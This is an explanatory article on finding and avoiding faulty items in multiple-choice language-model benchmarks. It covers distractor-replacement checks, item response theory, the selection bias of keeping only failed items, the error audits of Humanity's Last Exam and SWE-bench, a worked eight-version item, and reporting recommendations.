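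To find faulty items, the researchers replaced all the distractors with the names of unrelated cities. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%, because the key was usually the only option on the topic. They then read the 30 items on which models still failed. In 21 of these, the replacement had caused the failure. For example, every city is a correct answer to a question asking which option is *not* an example of something. The other nine had possible faults, including three wrong keys and an item in which a file conversion had turned fractions into dates.

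The method misses most faults. Among 373 MMLU questions that experts had reviewed, it identified two of the nine flawed ones. Adding a language-model judge raised this to four but produced seven false alarms. The method probably misses faults partly because replacing the distractors also removes any correct answer among them. The wrong key then becomes the only sensible option, and the models pick it. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding questions with a second correct answer, the fault that MMLU-Pro's repairs seem to have made more common.

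### Difficulty and discrimination

*Item response theory* estimates the ability of solvers and the properties of items from the same set of answers. In its three-parameter form, which Liu and colleagues used for LogiHard, the probability that a solver with ability θ gets an item right is

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The *difficulty* b is the ability at which the probability is halfway between the guessing level c and 1. The *discrimination* a sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. On an item with a = 1.6, b = 1 and c = 0.25, a solver is right 28% of the time at an ability of −1, 62.5% at an ability of 1, and 97% at an ability of 3. A good test needs items with high discrimination at the ability levels it is meant to compare.

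If strong models miss an item that weak models get right, *a* is negative and the curve slopes downwards. This is usually a sign that the answer key is wrong. Suppose nine of the ten strongest models answer £75 to the jacket question and one answers £80, while three of the ten weakest answer £75 and five answer £80. With the correct key, £75, the strong models score 90% and the weak ones 30%. If the key wrongly lists £80, the strong models score 10% and the weak ones 50%.

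In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used this pattern to find faulty items. If a benchmark's average score is a good summary of ability, models that get one item right should also tend to get the others right. They calculated how strongly each item correlated with the rest and asked experts to read the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 84% of these items were faulty.

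Some faults were in the scoring rather than the question. In one maths problem, the grading script accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong, although prices in the question had two decimal places. Faults in the questions can change rankings considerably. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K after an earlier team dealt with the benchmark's ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys.

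The method needs answers from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It also can't detect a fault in an item that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, because such an item doesn't correlate with anything.

Negative discrimination is harder to interpret in altered items, because it may be the effect the designer is looking for. A large model that has memorised a famous question may give the old answer to its altered version, while a smaller model that has never seen the question works it out. Truong and colleagues note that negative correlations can occur when items measure different abilities. A designer should therefore compare altered items with others of the same kind, and have an expert read the suspicious ones before removing any.

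The estimates must also come from actual answers. Liu and colleagues instead calculated difficulty from features of one model's written reasoning, such as its length. They assigned discrimination by the type of logical operator, from about 0.8 for "only" to 2.0 for combined "not" statements. An item with a wrong answer key would get the same high discrimination as a sound one.

Using actual answers from ten models, Balepur and colleagues found an average discrimination of 1.28 for items with two or more writing errors and 1.33 for the rest, although the direction of the difference in their text is the opposite of that in their table. The difference in discrimination is small, but it fits the idea that bad writing makes items harder without making them better at separating models.

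### Choosing items because models fail them

A common way to make a benchmark hard is to keep only the questions that current models get wrong. This also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have wrong keys and the model never picks the wrongly keyed option. If it gets a share s of the sound questions right, the share of faulty items among those it fails is

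$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95(1-s)}.$$

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Faulty items among those kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

This filter collects more errors as models improve, so a selection rule that worked reasonably well with the models of 2023 could produce a mostly faulty benchmark with current ones.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions, shows the risk. Its designers tested every question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). They began with over 70,000 trial questions, of which 13,000 went to expert reviewers (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam Results*). FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, later found that published evidence directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the chemistry and biology answers, and attributed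 this to the incentive used to build the benchmark (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*).

Besides the selection rule, the review process may have contributed to the errors. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Some of the contradictions may also reflect disputes within a field. The errors affected scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version, confirmed 668 items as correct and set aside 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on it than on the original.

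The same thing can happen to a benchmark without any deliberate filter, because the unsolved items gradually become the only ones that matter. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of programming tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best model at the time was failing 19% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the proposed successor, are also broken.

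LogiHard uses a subtler version of the same filter. Liu and colleagues kept the questions that led a model to reason in the most complicated way, which they measured partly by counting words such as "However" and "Wait". A confusing question or one with two defensible answers could produce the same signs of hesitation.

A designer can still select hard items, but experts should settle the answers before they see which questions the models failed. The models used for selection should also differ from those in the final comparison. Otherwise, the filter puts the selecting models at a disadvantage, because it removes the questions they answered correctly without doing the same for their competitors.

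### What each safeguard costs

No single check finds every kind of fault.

| Safeguard | Finds | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts answer without seeing the key | Wrong keys, ambiguity, second correct answers | Mistakes the experts share | Specialists' time |
| Language-model judges | Unclear wording, giveaways, weak distractors | Mistakes the judges share | One call per rule and item, plus false alarms |
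| Statistics on models' answers | Keys that strong models reject, grading faults | Items that all models pass or all fail | Answers from dozens of models |
| Construction by rule | Mistakes in assembling options | Errors in the original item | Writing the rules, and less varied items |

Expert review is the most direct way to check items, but it is hard to scale. When Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro, their reviewers found 844 incorrect answers and 1,263 unsuitable questions, as well as distractors that were correct. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control.

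Building items by rule takes little effort once the rules exist. After an automated check, Liu and colleagues had to regenerate only 2.3% of LogiHard's combined items. But any error in an original item's answer key carries over to every item built from it.

A sensible compromise is to use judges and statistics to flag suspicious items for experts, and to have the experts also read a random sample of the unflagged items. The sample is needed to estimate how many faults the automatic checks missed. If experts find no faults in 300 randomly chosen unflagged items, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among all unflagged items is below 1%.

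### Eight versions of one item

The following procedure combines the alterations from earlier sections. The seed item is "Which number has a square of 81?" Its options include 9 but not −9, so it has only one correct answer until the designer adds −9. Most distractors come from a specific error, such as halving 81 (40.5), doubling it (162) or squaring it (6,561).

All eight versions have six options, so the number of options is not a clue. They also have the same instructions, which are to choose the most complete correct option and to write "no valid option" if none is correct.

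The table shows the responses of three imagined solvers. The *full checker* evaluates every option and follows the instructions, so it always responds correctly. The *memoriser*, like the associator from the second section, picks the familiar answer, 9, wherever it appears, and notices if it is missing. The *eliminator* discards the options that look worst until one is left. It never chooses a none-option or declines, and it guesses when several options look equally good.

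| Version | Options | Full checker | Memoriser | Eliminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3, 3, 9, 40.5, 162, 6,561 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Reordered | 162, 9, −3, 6,561, 3, 40.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Fresh distractors | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9 | 9 | Guesses among six |
| True pair | −9, 3, 9, 40.5, 162, "Both 9 and −9" | "Both 9 and −9" | 9 (wrong) | Guesses among three |
| False pair | −3, 3, 9, 40.5, 162, "Both 3 and −3" | 9 | 9 | 9 |
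| None-option as key | −3, 3, 40.5, 162, 6,561, "None of the other answers" | The none-option | The none-option | A listed number (wrong) |
| None-option as distractor | −3, 3, 9, 40.5, 162, "None of the other answers" | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| No valid option | −3, 3, 27, 40.5, 162, 6,561 | "No valid option" | "No valid option" | A listed number (wrong) |

The memoriser fails only the true pair, so it averages 87.5%, while the eliminator would average about 56%. A single average could make memorisation look like good reasoning. To expose the memoriser more reliably, a designer can add a version with a decisive change, such as "Which number has a square of 64?", and list both 8 and 9 as options.

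The other versions rule out simpler habits. Reordering the options detects a model that remembers only the letter of the answer. The false pair detects one that always chooses "Both", and using the none-option as a distractor detects one that always chooses it.

With many seed items, the procedure is as follows:

1. Have two specialists answer each seed item without seeing the key, and drop the item if they disagree with each other or with the key.
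2. Build the eight versions with a script, using lists of verified second answers and distractors.
3. Have the specialists judge every option in the new versions, especially where the correct response has changed.
4. Give the versions to separate groups of people who know the subject, and revise those that unexpectedly confuse them.
5. Run each model several times on every version, in separate conversations.
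6. Have specialists read the items with negative discrimination, and remove any faulty ones for all models alike.

### What a report should state

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers who reuse a dataset explain their changes and compare results with the original. For altered items, a report should state:

- the ability the test is meant to measure, and why the alteration should reveal it
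- the source of the seed items, and how many the designers removed at each stage and why
- who checked the keys, whether they could see the published answers, and how often they agreed
- which models wrote, filtered or judged items, and whether the test also ranks them
- the exact prompt, reasoning settings, scoring rule and guessing floor
- the results for each version separately, including how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right
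- how much results varied when models answered the unchanged items again
- the scores of people who know the subject, on both original and altered items
- the scores with and without the items whose keys remain in dispute
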